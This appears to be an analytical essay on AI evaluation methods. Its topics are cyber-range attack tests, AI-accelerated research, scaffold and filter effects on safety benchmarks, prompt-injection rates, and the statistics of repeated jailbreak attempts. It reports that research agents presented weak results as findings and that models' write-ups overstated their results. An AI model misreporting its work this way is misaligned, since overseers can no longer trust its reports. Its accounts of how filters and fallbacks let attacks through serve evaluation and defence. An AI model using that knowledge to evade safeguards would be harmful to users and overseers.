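The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking ability both with single challenges, such as finding and exploiting one weakness, and with *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which a model has to carry out an entire attack. The Decoder reports that AISI built a range called "The Last Ones" because isolated challenges don't show whether a model can link dozens of steps across many machines. The attack has 32 steps, each of which may take the model many actions, and AISI estimates that human experts would need about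 20 hours to complete it.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack on the range. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the model had a 73% success rate on expert-level single challenges. On the range, it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps and finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

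Opus 4.6 did half of the steps, but its completion rate stayed at zero. If one step is too hard for a model, every attempt ends at or before that step. Getting better at the earlier steps will raise the average number of steps the model completes, but it won't complete an attack until it can get past the hard one.

The average only loosely limits the number of completions. Ten attempts that average 22 steps add up to 220 steps. They could include no completions, if every attempt stopped at step 22, or as many as six, since six full attacks of 32 steps take up 192 steps and leave 28 for the other four attempts. An average of 16 allows anything from zero to five completions. So a model that averaged 16 steps could have completed the attack five times, while a model that averaged 22 never completed it.

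Mythos Preview's three full attacks account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across ten attempts. Its seven failed attempts therefore averaged about 18 steps, not much more than Opus 4.6's average of 16, so most of the six-step improvement came from the three full attacks. This looks more like a model that sometimes gets past a barrier than one that gets a little further every time, though ten attempts is a small sample.

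AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. If the attempts are independent, 6 successes are compatible with a true success rate between about 26% and 88%, and 3 successes with a rate between about 7% and 65%, so the counts can't establish which model is better at this attack. Zero successes in ten attempts wouldn't show that a model is harmless either, because a model that succeeds a quarter of the time has about a 6% chance of failing all ten.

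The newer version also finished AISI's second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes this range as a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. It remained unsolved after a model had completed all 32 steps of the other range, so the number of steps is a bad guide to difficulty. Averaging the number of steps completed treats every step as equal progress, even though the steps evidently aren't equal.

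AISI learned less from single challenges as models improved. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones, which take a human expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. It finished the ranges less reliably, partly because small errors compound over many steps. Someone who saw only the challenge results might therefore overestimate its performance on the ranges. AISI notes that its ranges are small, have no active defenders, and start after the attacker has got into the network. Completing a range is much closer to a real attack than solving a challenge is, but it still leaves out obstacles that might stop a real attacker.

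### How much faster AI research gets when AI writes the code

If AI could do AI research, each generation of models could help to build the next, perhaps faster than people could check them. One way to watch for this is to measure how much of the work AI already does. *When AI Builds AI* is a report on a July 2025 workshop held by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It says that some observers take the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

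Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) does not fit either reading neatly. It found that AI was automating some components of the company's AI research, with humans still involved, but that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration".

*Amdahl's law*, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl, explains how AI can speed up some components a great deal without making research as a whole much faster. Suppose a project takes one unit of time. AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the rest takes as long as before. The project now takes (1 − *p*) for the untouched work plus *p*/*s* for the accelerated work, so

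overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If AI makes 80% of the work ten times faster, the project takes 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28 of its original time, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. The work that AI doesn't speed up rises from 20% of the project's time to 71% (0.2/0.28). Even if AI did the other 80% instantly, the project would go only five times as fast.

Something like this may already be happening in other sciences. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported saving nearly seven hours a week with AI. On a 40-hour week, that would make the same work about 1.2 times as fast. But they also reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and strong demand for ways to check AI's output.

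The *p* in the formula is a share of time, not the share of code that AI writes. Suppose writing code takes up 30% of a research project, and AI writes 80% of that code ten times faster than a person would. Then *p* is only 0.24, and the whole project goes about 1.3 times as fast, instead of the 3.6 times we would get by using 0.8 as *p*. Counting tasks has the same problem. The research group Epoch AI has divided AI research into more than sixty tasks, much as O*NET divides occupations, and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. The ratings help show where AI is weak, but calculating *p* also requires knowing how long each task takes.

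People who agree about how much AI helps individual researchers can still disagree about how much it speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large as the one it had observed, or about fortyfold if the observed gain was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of this estimate and predicts that making research labour 40 times faster would much more than double progress. Under Amdahl's law, a fortyfold speed-up doubles the overall pace only if the accelerated work originally took about 51% of the time. The other 49% would have to go to things that faster researchers can't speed up, such as waiting for experiments to run.

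The law probably can't settle this, because it assumes that people carry on with the same project in the same way. If writing code takes almost no time, researchers may switch to experiments that need more code and less of whatever is scarce, and so gain more than the law predicts. They may gain less if checking AI's work takes time that the original project didn't need.

### Giving AI a whole research project

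Evaluators can avoid having to weight component tasks by giving an agent an entire project. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, did this with the research questions from two unpublished, human-written papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The people who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they would conference submissions.

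The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the reviewers rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents proposed directions similar to the human authors' own, but tested them on small or artificial datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the model budget unspent. Other AI programs reviewed the drafts and raised many of the objections that the human reviewers later made, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, and saw nearly all the same failures.

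Two projects are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method partly because of a problem with the usual alternative, which is to send AI-written papers to a conference for anonymous review. A developer can submit many papers and announce only the one that is accepted, so outsiders don't learn how many were rejected.

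*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models each had 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a training method. Their results were compared with a recent human-made method that neither model had seen. Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. Its score fell to 15% when the comparison used similar amounts of training time and excluded the gain from rerunning nearly identical experiments until one looked good. Both models' write-ups overstated the results.

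The two tests suggest different weaknesses in models' ability to do research. The agents in the Kirgis study were good at engineering and bad at judging what was worth doing. Owen and Bye found that models fell short of the human result even when they had memorized the original paper or had its text in front of them. So, at least for this one method, carrying out a known idea was still a bottleneck, and people would have needed to provide more than the idea.

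### The pace of progress at whole companies

An agent that fails at complete projects might still speed up a company whose researchers do the parts it can't. Measuring that effect requires treating the company or the whole field as the unit of analysis. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) separates inputs, such as how much staff use agents, from the research process and from outputs. The outputs include lines of code changed, the number of experiments and a general index of model capabilities. Only the index comes close to measuring whether research achieved more, since lines of code, though an output for a programmer, are a component of a research project.

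Evidence at this level is mixed. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes an assessment of Anthropic by the evaluation group METR. METR estimated that capabilities had recently been advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with research. If AI alone had doubled the pace, then by Amdahl's law it must have sped up at least half of the original work, no matter how fast it did that work. That is a much larger role than the failed projects would suggest, and it's possible because Anthropic's researchers were there to choose the questions and reject bad results.

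Google's report had found no such acceleration a month earlier. Yet The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent progress. Kavukcuoglu gave the interview in November, and practice may have changed since the report. The two statements are also about different quantities, because AI can contribute a lot to a lab's progress without the lab progressing faster than before, for instance if the remaining problems have become harder.

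METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked at series of records in algorithmic efficiency, such as the time it takes to train a small language model. In August, none of the series showed a clear change of pace, though two included records set with AI's help. METR found this puzzling because in January another group had reported AI improving on the best known result in all five optimization problems it tried. The two findings are compatible if people pick problems that suit AI, or if AI's records replace ones that people would have set at about the same time. METR didn't claim to have the explanation.

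### When someone else can do the missing part

A high average score across component tasks overstates the danger if the AI fails at a component the project can't do without. But if the person using the AI can do that component, the AI's failure to complete the whole project alone understates the danger. In a hypothetical project, three independent tasks must all succeed. A novice succeeds at each of the first two tasks 50% of the time and at the third 10% of the time. A specialist does no better on the first two but succeeds at the third 90% of the time. AI raises both people's success rate on each of the first two tasks to 90% and doesn't help with the third. It therefore raises the novice's chance of completing the project from 2.5% to about 8%, and the specialist's from 22.5% to about 73%.

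| Who attempts the project | Average success per task | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 37% | 2.5% |
| Novice with AI | 63% | 8.1% |
| Specialist | 63% | 22.5% |
| Specialist with AI | 90% | 72.9% |

AI multiplies the chance of finishing the project by about 3.2 for both people, but it adds 50 percentage points for the specialist and less than 6 for the novice. The novice with AI and the specialist without it have the same average success rate per task, yet the specialist is nearly three times as likely to finish the project.

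The example also shows that an all-or-nothing outcome can make improvement harder to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise from 2.5% to 8.1%, a trial would need about 250 novices in each group, compared with only about 20 for the improvement on the first task. With about 75 in each group, the trial would probably show that AI helps with some tasks but makes no statistically significant difference to project completion, even though the chance of finishing had more than tripled. Hong and colleagues' results are similar to this, but they would look much the same if AI hadn't helped with the project at all. Because their participants were novices working alone, the trial also can't show how much AI would help a group that already included someone good at cloning.

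Developers rely on the same structure when they argue that a model is safe to release. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.6, OpenAI argues that severe harm takes a chain of successful steps and that its safeguards put barriers along the chain, so an attacker who gets through one step should still fail at another. This argument is reasonable for an attacker who depends on the model for every step, but weaker for one who can do the blocked step without help or with another model. To know how much a barrier lowers the risk, an evaluator has to know which steps the likely attackers can already do.

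## The model and the deployed system around it

Many of the safeguards that developers rely on when they release a model, such as filters, instructions and permission checks, are outside the model itself. A tester can include all, some or none of them. The unit of analysis may be the model alone, the model in a scaffold, or the whole product that people use, and safety figures can differ greatly between them.

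### What a deployed system adds

*How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), guidance from Singapore's AI safety institute, describes how one fault, making things up, can cause different failures in different systems. A model on its own may invent a historical fact. A customer-service chatbot may invent a refund policy. If the chatbot can also issue refunds, it may process the wrong one or tell a customer that it has paid when it hasn't. A test of the model's written answers can't record those last two failures, because the model alone can't issue refunds.

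Other additions can make a system safer than its model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of its chat service improved the model's handling of harmful requests. Filters can stop a dangerous request before it reaches the model. Helper models can check a draft answer, but they can also split up a task so that each receives only a fragment of the user's request.

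*Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, defines what it tests as the combination of the model, its harness (also called a scaffold) and the environment the model works in. Changing any of the three creates a different system to test.

### Whether safety belongs to the model

The best-known case against treating the model as the unit of analysis is *AI safety is not a model property*, a 2024 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that the AI community assumes, mostly without saying so, that safety is a property of models. They think this assumption explains why companies invest so much in attacking their own models before release, and why policymakers look for a threshold of training computation above which a model becomes risky. They compare building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. For example, an email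 asking staff to open an attached file may be an ordinary company notice or the start of a fraud. The model writes the same text either way, so nobody can tell from the output alone whether it did something unsafe.

*AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a reply published soon afterwards, objects to the blanket claim. It argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, and others at the level of the system or the setting in which people use it. The two essays disagree less than their titles suggest, because the first is mainly about what determines harm and the reply is mainly about where to intervene.

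Safety engineers had already faced a version of this dispute. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) notes that engineers traditionally assess a system in its context of use, such as a self-driving car on particular roads in particular weather. Researchers studying the most advanced AI models usually look at hazards that don't depend on one application, such as whether a model can evade human control or explain how to make a bomb.

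Testing a deployed system estimates what users actually encounter, but there are still good reasons to test the model itself. A model test estimates how the model might behave if the safeguards fail. One model can also end up in thousands of products, and its developer can't test them all. Anyone who downloads an open model can run it without the developer's filters. Even a single company may sell the same model with different protections. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights (the numbers a model learns in training), but Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for vetted users, so we can't infer much about what those users could do from a low failure rate for Fable 5.1 as a product.

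### Six models in four configurations

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, measured how much a scaffold changes the results of ordinary safety benchmarks. He put the same 2,617 questions to six models in four configurations, which gave 62,808 scored answers. The questions came from four benchmarks, on social bias, common misconceptions, sycophancy (agreeing with users to please them) and whether a model refuses the right requests. The configurations were:

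- **Direct:** the model gets the question and a standard system prompt.
- **ReAct:** the model reasons for up to five rounds before it answers. ReAct agents normally have tools as well, but Gringras left them out to isolate the effect of the reasoning.
- **Multi-agent:** a second copy of the model criticizes the first one's answer, which the first can then revise up to twice.
- **Map-reduce:** the model splits the question into smaller ones, answers each separately and combines the results.

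Gringras pre-registered the study by publicly recording his hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting the data. He also decided in advance to treat differences under 2 percentage points as practically zero. He reports ten departures from the plan, including adding a sixth model and using a different statistical estimator, and he replaced the sycophancy questions after some early data collection.

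The models gave safe answers 72.8% of the time when asked directly, 72.1% with ReAct and 72.2% with the multi-agent scaffold. Both differences from direct questioning were within the 2-point margin. With map-reduce, the rate fell by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1) to 65.5%, or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

These averages hide large differences between models. The table shows the share of safe answers on all four benchmarks and on the sycophancy questions alone.

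| Model | All benchmarks, direct | All benchmarks, map-reduce | Sycophancy, direct | Sycophancy, map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.1% | 69.5% | 49.0% | 32.2% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | 66.8% | 32.2% | 33.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 63.7% | 42.6% | 45.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | 55.1% | 34.6% | 30.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.5% | 70.2% | 6.0% | 19.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | 67.9% | 11.0% | 29.8% |

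Changing the unit from the model to the model in a map-reduce scaffold reverses several comparisons. DeepSeek scored 3 points higher than Llama when asked directly, but almost 13 points lower under map-reduce. Opus's lead over Gemini shrank from more than 15 points to about zero. The milder scaffolds also lowered some models' scores. With the critic, GPT-5.2 lost 3.2 points and Mistral lost 3.9, while Llama gained 3.7.

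### The missing answer options

Gringras found that much of the loss under map-reduce came from how the scaffold handled multiple-choice questions, rather than from weakened safety training. Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice. He traced 1,285 of the smaller calls that the scaffolds made to the models, and found that the answer options reached at most 4% of the map-reduce calls that worked on sub-questions. The model therefore worked on most sub-questions without seeing the options, and then had to pick a letter at the end.

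Gringras then built a version of map-reduce that passed the options along, and tried it on questions about bias and misconceptions. This recovered 89% of the loss for Opus, 73% for Mistral, 64% for DeepSeek and 40% for GPT-5.2. Llama's score fell slightly further, from 69.3% to 66.0%, and he didn't test Gemini. So the missing options explain most of the loss for three models and less than half of it for a fourth.

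A separate experiment measured the effect of question format alone. Five models answered 220 questions twice, once with answer options and once in their own words.

| Questions | Multiple-choice | Open-ended | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 points |
| Social bias | 83.0% | 99.2% | +16.2 points |
| Common misconceptions | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 points |
| Facts about AI (control) | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 points |
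| General knowledge (control) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 points |

Many of the bias questions don't contain enough information to answer them, and the right response is to say so. Models almost always did this when answering in their own words, but sometimes picked a person when given a list of options. On the general-knowledge questions, the options helped because they always included the right answer. The two controls make it unlikely that the scoring was simply more lenient for open-ended answers, since that should have raised the open-ended scores on the controls too.

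The format also affected how much the models' scores differed. Scores on the bias questions ranged from 78% to 87% with answer options, and from 97.5% to 100% without them. Someone choosing a model for a chat service might have given weight to a difference that would mostly disappear in open-ended conversation.

When Gringras kept the format the same, map-reduce typically changed scores by less than 2 points. This doesn't fully agree with the earlier experiment, in which 11% to 60% of the loss remained even though the models could see the options. The format study used only 60 to 90 questions per benchmark, so it could have missed a moderate effect on a single model. Even so, the 7.3 points are a poor estimate of how much less safe a map-reduce product would be in open conversation. They are more relevant to a product that chooses from a list, such as one that sorts messages into categories.

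The wording of a scaffold's instructions also mattered. In another pre-registered experiment, Gringras passed answers through a chain of extra steps. A chain with neutral instructions made little difference on the bias questions. When the instructions strongly urged the model to look for bias, every model did worse, by 2 points (Opus) to 22 points (Mistral), because models abandoned correct answers. Similar instructions to look for misconceptions improved answers to the misconception questions. A developer who adds a bias reviewer to a product could therefore make its answers worse, and a test of the bare model wouldn't reveal it.

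### One scaffold, opposite effects

On sycophancy, map-reduce lowered Opus's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama's by 18.8. Opus had the best score when asked directly, but under map-reduce it fell behind both GPT-5.2 and Mistral. These differences don't show in the average, where all three scaffolds appear to help slightly, by 2.1 to 2.5 points.

Gringras looked for an explanation in the sub-questions that the models wrote for themselves. The test questions describe a user with political views and then ask for the model's opinion. Opus copied these views into its sub-questions in half of the cases, and Llama in a quarter. Opus resisted agreeing with the user 18.7% of the time when it copied the views and 46.0% of the time when it didn't. The copying is a plausible explanation, but Gringras hadn't planned the analysis in advance, and the copying didn't happen at random. Models may copy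 a user's politics mainly when the question is political, and those questions may be harder to begin with.

Gemini's 6.0% has a different problem. The scoring program couldn't read 70.5% of the model's answers to these questions, and Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe. Among Gemini's readable answers to the direct questions, 31.2% resisted the user's opinion. The 6.0% is a rate per question, and the 31.2% is a rate per readable answer. A company whose software needs a readable answer may want the rate per question, while someone studying the model's tendency to flatter should prefer the rate per readable answer.

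### Whether one number can describe a model's safety

Many readers would like a single safety score for each model. Gringras tested whether his data could support one using the *generalizability coefficient*,

*G* = *V* / (*V* + *E*),

where *V* is the variance between models in their true overall safety and *E* is the variance of the error in a model's average score. If all benchmarks rank the models in the same order, *G* is close to 1. If each benchmark gives an unrelated order, the disagreement counts as error and *G* is close to 0.

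Gringras estimated the reliability at 0.000, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.752. He concludes that combining the benchmarks is "statistically incoherent", but the interval doesn't support a claim that strong. Results from six models and four benchmarks are too few to rule out fairly good reliability.

The weaker conclusion still holds: these data give no good reason to rank models by overall safety. Some of the disagreement between rankings also comes from the scoring rule. Gringras's example is Gemini, which ranks second on bias and last on sycophancy, but it would not rank last if he had excluded its unreadable sycophancy answers.

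The study has other limits. Its scaffolds had no tools, memory or access to documents, so they were much simpler than real products. The questions measure bias and flattery, not help with weapons or hacking, and the models date from February 2026. Gringras built the testing software mainly with Claude Opus 4.6, which then ranked as the safest model, though his main conclusions hold when that model is excluded. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, his plain-language account, reports that three of his five directional predictions failed. He also nearly published a spurious 48-point gap caused by a bug in the program that read the answers.

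### A filter that passed requests to an older model

A filter can change a safety figure by changing which model answers. Fable 5.1 has filters that detect dangerous requests about hacking and biology. When the hacking filter flags a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic's September 2026 card includes this fallback in its prompt injection tests.

In one test, the security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker against Fable 5.1 as a coding agent. The attacks succeeded on 9.26% of attempts. But Opus 4.8 had answered 95% of the requests that received a valid response. Attacks succeeded on 9.77% of the requests that went to Opus 4.8, and on none of the 369 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. If a share *w* of requests goes to the fallback model, then

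system rate = *w* × fallback rate + (1 − *w*) × direct rate,

which here is 0.95 × 9.77% + 0.05 × 0%, or about 9.3%. The figure published for Fable 5.1 is almost entirely a measurement of Opus 4.8. A filter meant to prevent one kind of harm had apparently left users more exposed to another.

This test doesn't show whether Fable 5.1 would have resisted the 95% of attacks that the filter blocked. None of the 369 requests that reached the model succeeded. If those requests were independent, that result rules out a success rate above about 0.8% for requests of that kind. But the filter is more likely to block an attack that contains obvious hacking instructions, so the attacks that reached Fable 5.1 may have been the weaker ones, and Opus 4.8 might have resisted them too. From this test alone, the full set of attacks could have a success rate anywhere from 0% to 95% against Fable 5.1 without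 the filter.

Other tests in the same card narrow this down. The approximate figures in the table follow from the percentages that Anthropic gives.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Share that fell back | Attacks that succeeded after a fallback | Attacks that succeeded directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 95% | 9.77% | 0 of 369 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | about 64% | about 89% | 0 of 2,826 |
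| Browser | 16% | 21 of about 176 (12%) | 8 of about 924 (0.9%) |
| Fixed set of attacks | 23% | 1 of 1,653 (0.06%) | 4 of 5,471 (0.07%) |

The best evidence that Fable 5.1 is robust comes from the stronger coding attacker. More than a third of its requests reached the model, and none of those attacks worked. The same attacker did succeed against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 on requests that those models answered themselves, so the filters let some effective attacks through. The comparison isn't exact, because the filters trigger at different rates for each model.

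The last two rows show that Fable 5.1 isn't immune. It also did no better than Opus 4.8 on the fixed set of attacks. The large gaps appear in tests whose attacks were developed against older Claude models. Gray Swan trained its first coding attacker against such models, and Anthropic developed the browser attacks against Opus 4.7. Those attacks may work better against Opus 4.8 for that reason. If so, attacks developed against Fable 5.1 would show a smaller gap.

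A fair comparison would send every attack to both models with the filter switched off. Outside testers can't do this, because Anthropic now requires them to keep its blocking filters on.

The 9.26% figure also leaves out the effect of probes, which many of Anthropic's products use to check for hidden instructions in the material an agent reads. With probes on, the rate fell to 2.05%. In the browser test, 2.64% of attacks succeeded without the extra safeguards, but Anthropic notes that this configuration doesn't exist in the tested product. With the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded. The most useful figure for a user is the one for the configuration they have.

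Fallback had a smaller effect in Anthropic's audit of general behaviour, which covered about 720 simulated investigations per model. The system scored slightly worse than the model alone because the fallback models answered some requests that Mythos 5.1 would have refused. Anthropic adds that those models are less capable, so their help may be less useful to someone with bad intentions. A count of harmful answers doesn't reflect this difference, because weak and expert help count equally.

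### Attacks on a model and on an agent

The 2025 study *Mind the Gap* also compared OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash alone and as agents. It introduced AgentSeer, a tool that breaks an agent's run into individual actions so that testers can attack it at each one. When the models were tested alone, attacks achieved 39% of their goals against GPT-OSS and 50% against Gemini, so GPT-OSS looked safer.

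The researchers then reused attacks that had worked on the bare models against agents built on them. These succeeded 57% of the time against the GPT-OSS agent and 28% against the Gemini agent, which reverses the order found for the bare models. The agent percentages count only attacks that had already worked once, so their denominator differs from that of the bare-model percentages. Multiplying the two rates for each model gives a rough share of the original goals that the reused attacks would achieve, about 22% for GPT-OSS (0.39 × 0.57) and 14% for Gemini (0.50 × 0.28), so the order still reverses.

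The evidence is thin, though. A companion paper on GPT-OSS alone, also called *Mind the Gap* (2025), shows that the 39% comes from 15 successes on 38 goals. If Gemini was tested on a similar number of goals, the models differed by about four successes. Both models are also old now.

The study's other main finding doesn't depend on comparing the two models. Attacks that the researchers adapted to the agent's situation achieved goals that attacks on the bare model had not. Attacks also succeeded more often when the agent was calling tools. So a test of the bare model can overstate the danger of old attacks, many of which stop working inside an agent, and understate the danger of new ones.

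Larger benchmarks also find that the scaffold can change which model looks safer. *HarnessRisk* (2026) tested 14 combinations of model and scaffold on 128 workflows and found that safety rankings could change substantially from one scaffold to another. *V³AST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, reports that the scaffold affects the safety of stronger models more than that of weaker ones.

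The model still matters a great deal. *V³AST-Bench* found that Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol, run in the same scaffold, each passed 97.2% of the tasks that measured ability alone, but their attack success rates differed by 39 points. That difference must come from the models. It is hard to reconcile with a literal reading of Narayanan and Kapoor's title, but it fits their point that harm depends on context.

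*HarnessSafe* (2026) treats each combination of model and scaffold as one unit. Which product looks safer depends on the measure: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol scored better than Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 on how early it contained attacks (62.3 against 58.7), but had a higher attack success rate (3.96% against 1.27%). Because the products differ in both model and scaffold, this comparison can't show which of the two caused the differences in scores. *HarnessSafe* therefore includes a second experiment that keeps Claude Code and changes only the model.

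### Guidance and law

Singapore AISI's guidance grew out of a December 2025 meeting of the international network of government AI institutes. It advises evaluators to access a system as its users do, with the same tools, filters and memory, but in an environment where mistakes can't affect live services. Evaluators should record both the outcome and the steps that led to it, and test individual components when something goes wrong. For some types of failure, the guidance recommends accepting no instances in testing, however good the average result is. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) adds that developers should repeat safety tests whenever they change the model, its instructions, its tools or the way these work together.

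This advice makes results more relevant but harder to compare, as Singapore AISI acknowledges. A hospital's system and a bank's system face different tests, even if both contain the same model. Comparison is difficult even with a single model. Gringras describes how, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes gave one model the same mathematics test and got different results because they had read its answers differently and set different limits on answer length. *AI Safety Evaluations Need to Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) argues for auditing how components affect one another, in addition to testing models. Such an audit might catch problems like the one with the Fable 5.1 fallback, which came from the interaction between a filter and an older model.

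Laws also use more than one unit. Anthropic's card names the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act among the rules the company has to meet. The code belongs to the EU's AI Act, which sets separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models and companies that provide or use high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants. A hiring tool and the model inside it can therefore fall under different rules and be the responsibility of different companies. California's act places its duties on developers, and a developer comes under it by training a sufficiently large model.

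## The arithmetic of repeated attempts

An attacker who fails can usually try again. A rate per attempt, such as the 9.26% for prompt injections against Fable 5.1, is therefore a poor guide to how many *targets* a persistent attacker would break. A target is one thing the attacker wants the model to do, such as answer a particular harmful request, and the attacker breaks it if at least one attempt succeeds. The share of targets broken also depends on how many attempts the attacker makes and on how the successes are spread across targets. Because of that spread, a system with a smaller share of targets broken than another after one attempt can have a much larger share broken after a hundred.

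### From one attempt to many

Suppose that each attempt on a target succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, and all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 18% after ten attempts and 87% after a hundred. This chance grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts at first, then levels off because the attacker has probably succeeded already.

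Real targets differ in difficulty. If there are *T* targets and target *i* has its own probability *p*ᵢ, we have to apply the formula to each target and then average:

expected share of targets broken = (1/*T*) × sum of [1 − (1 − *p*ᵢ)^*k*].

With more than one attempt, this is always lower than the result of putting the average *p* into the first formula, unless all the targets have the same *p*. Take two targets with an average of 10%. If both are at 10%, two attempts on each break 19% of targets on average. If one is at 20% and the other at 0%, two attempts break the first with a probability of 36% and never break the second, which averages 18%. The attacker gains nothing from breaking the same target twice, and repeat successes are more common when the easy targets are very easy. (Mathematically, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* is a concave function of *p*, so this is a case of Jensen's inequality.)

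*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested two defences for the same model on 100 harmful requests, with 100 attempts at each request. The first defence stopped 99.8% of attempts and the second 95.6%, yet attackers succeeded at least once on 12 requests under the first and 10 under the second. Applied to the average rates, the simple formula predicts about 18 and 99. The second defence let through roughly 440 attempts, all on the same 10 requests, while the first let through only about 20, spread over 12. The counts of 12 and 10 are too close to show which defence is better, but the first defence's success rate for attackers was 22 times lower per attempt and gave no visible advantage against a persistent attacker.

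### When the curves cross

Two hypothetical systems illustrate the reversal. System A fails on 2% of attempts at every target. System B fails on half of the attempts at one target in ten and never fails on the other targets.

| Attempts per target | Targets broken, System A | Targets broken, System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 9.6% | 9.7% |
| 6 | 11.4% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 10.0% |
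| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

A looks safer than B up to five attempts, but less safe from six onwards. After a hundred attempts, A has failed on almost nine times as many targets as B.

For any *p* above zero, (1 − *p*)^*k* approaches zero as *k* grows. The share of targets broken therefore approaches the share with a nonzero *p*, however small that *p* is. This share is 100% for A and 10% for B, so the curves had to cross. The number of attempts needed can be very large, though. A target that breaks once in a million attempts has only a 0.01% chance of breaking within a hundred, so it adds almost nothing to the share broken within that budget.

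The curves for some pairs of systems can't cross. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, define *G*(*τ*) as the share of targets whose success probability is at least *τ*. They prove that the at-least-one rate is a weighted average of *G*(*τ*) over all thresholds from 0 to 1, with weights *k*(1 − *τ*)^(*k* − 1). At *k* = 1 all thresholds have equal weight, which gives the average success rate. At *k* = 100, about 63% of the weight is on thresholds below 1%. If one system's *G* is no higher than another's at every threshold, it looks at least as safe for every number of attempts. A and B don't meet this condition. A has more vulnerable targets at a threshold of 1% (100% against 10%), but B has more at a threshold of 10% (10% against none).

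Success-rate curves also cross in real tests. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared attack methods on GPT-4.1-mini. One method had a lower success rate than another on a single attempt but had overtaken it by 15 attempts. After 1,000 attempts per request, it had succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the other.

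Which system is safer may depend on how many attempts an attacker gets, so limiting attempts can change the ranking. A would be the better system to deploy if a developer could reliably cut off attackers after three tries, but B would be better if attackers could open new accounts and keep trying.

### One attempt compared with 392

Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that compared two ways of getting the model Llama 2 to comply with harmful requests. It reported success rates of 89% and 31%, and concluded that the method with 89% was more effective. But the 31% came from one response per request, while the 89% was, in effect, the share of requests for which at least one of 392 responses succeeded. (Strictly, a separate program picked the most promising of the 392 responses for judging, which made only a modest difference.)

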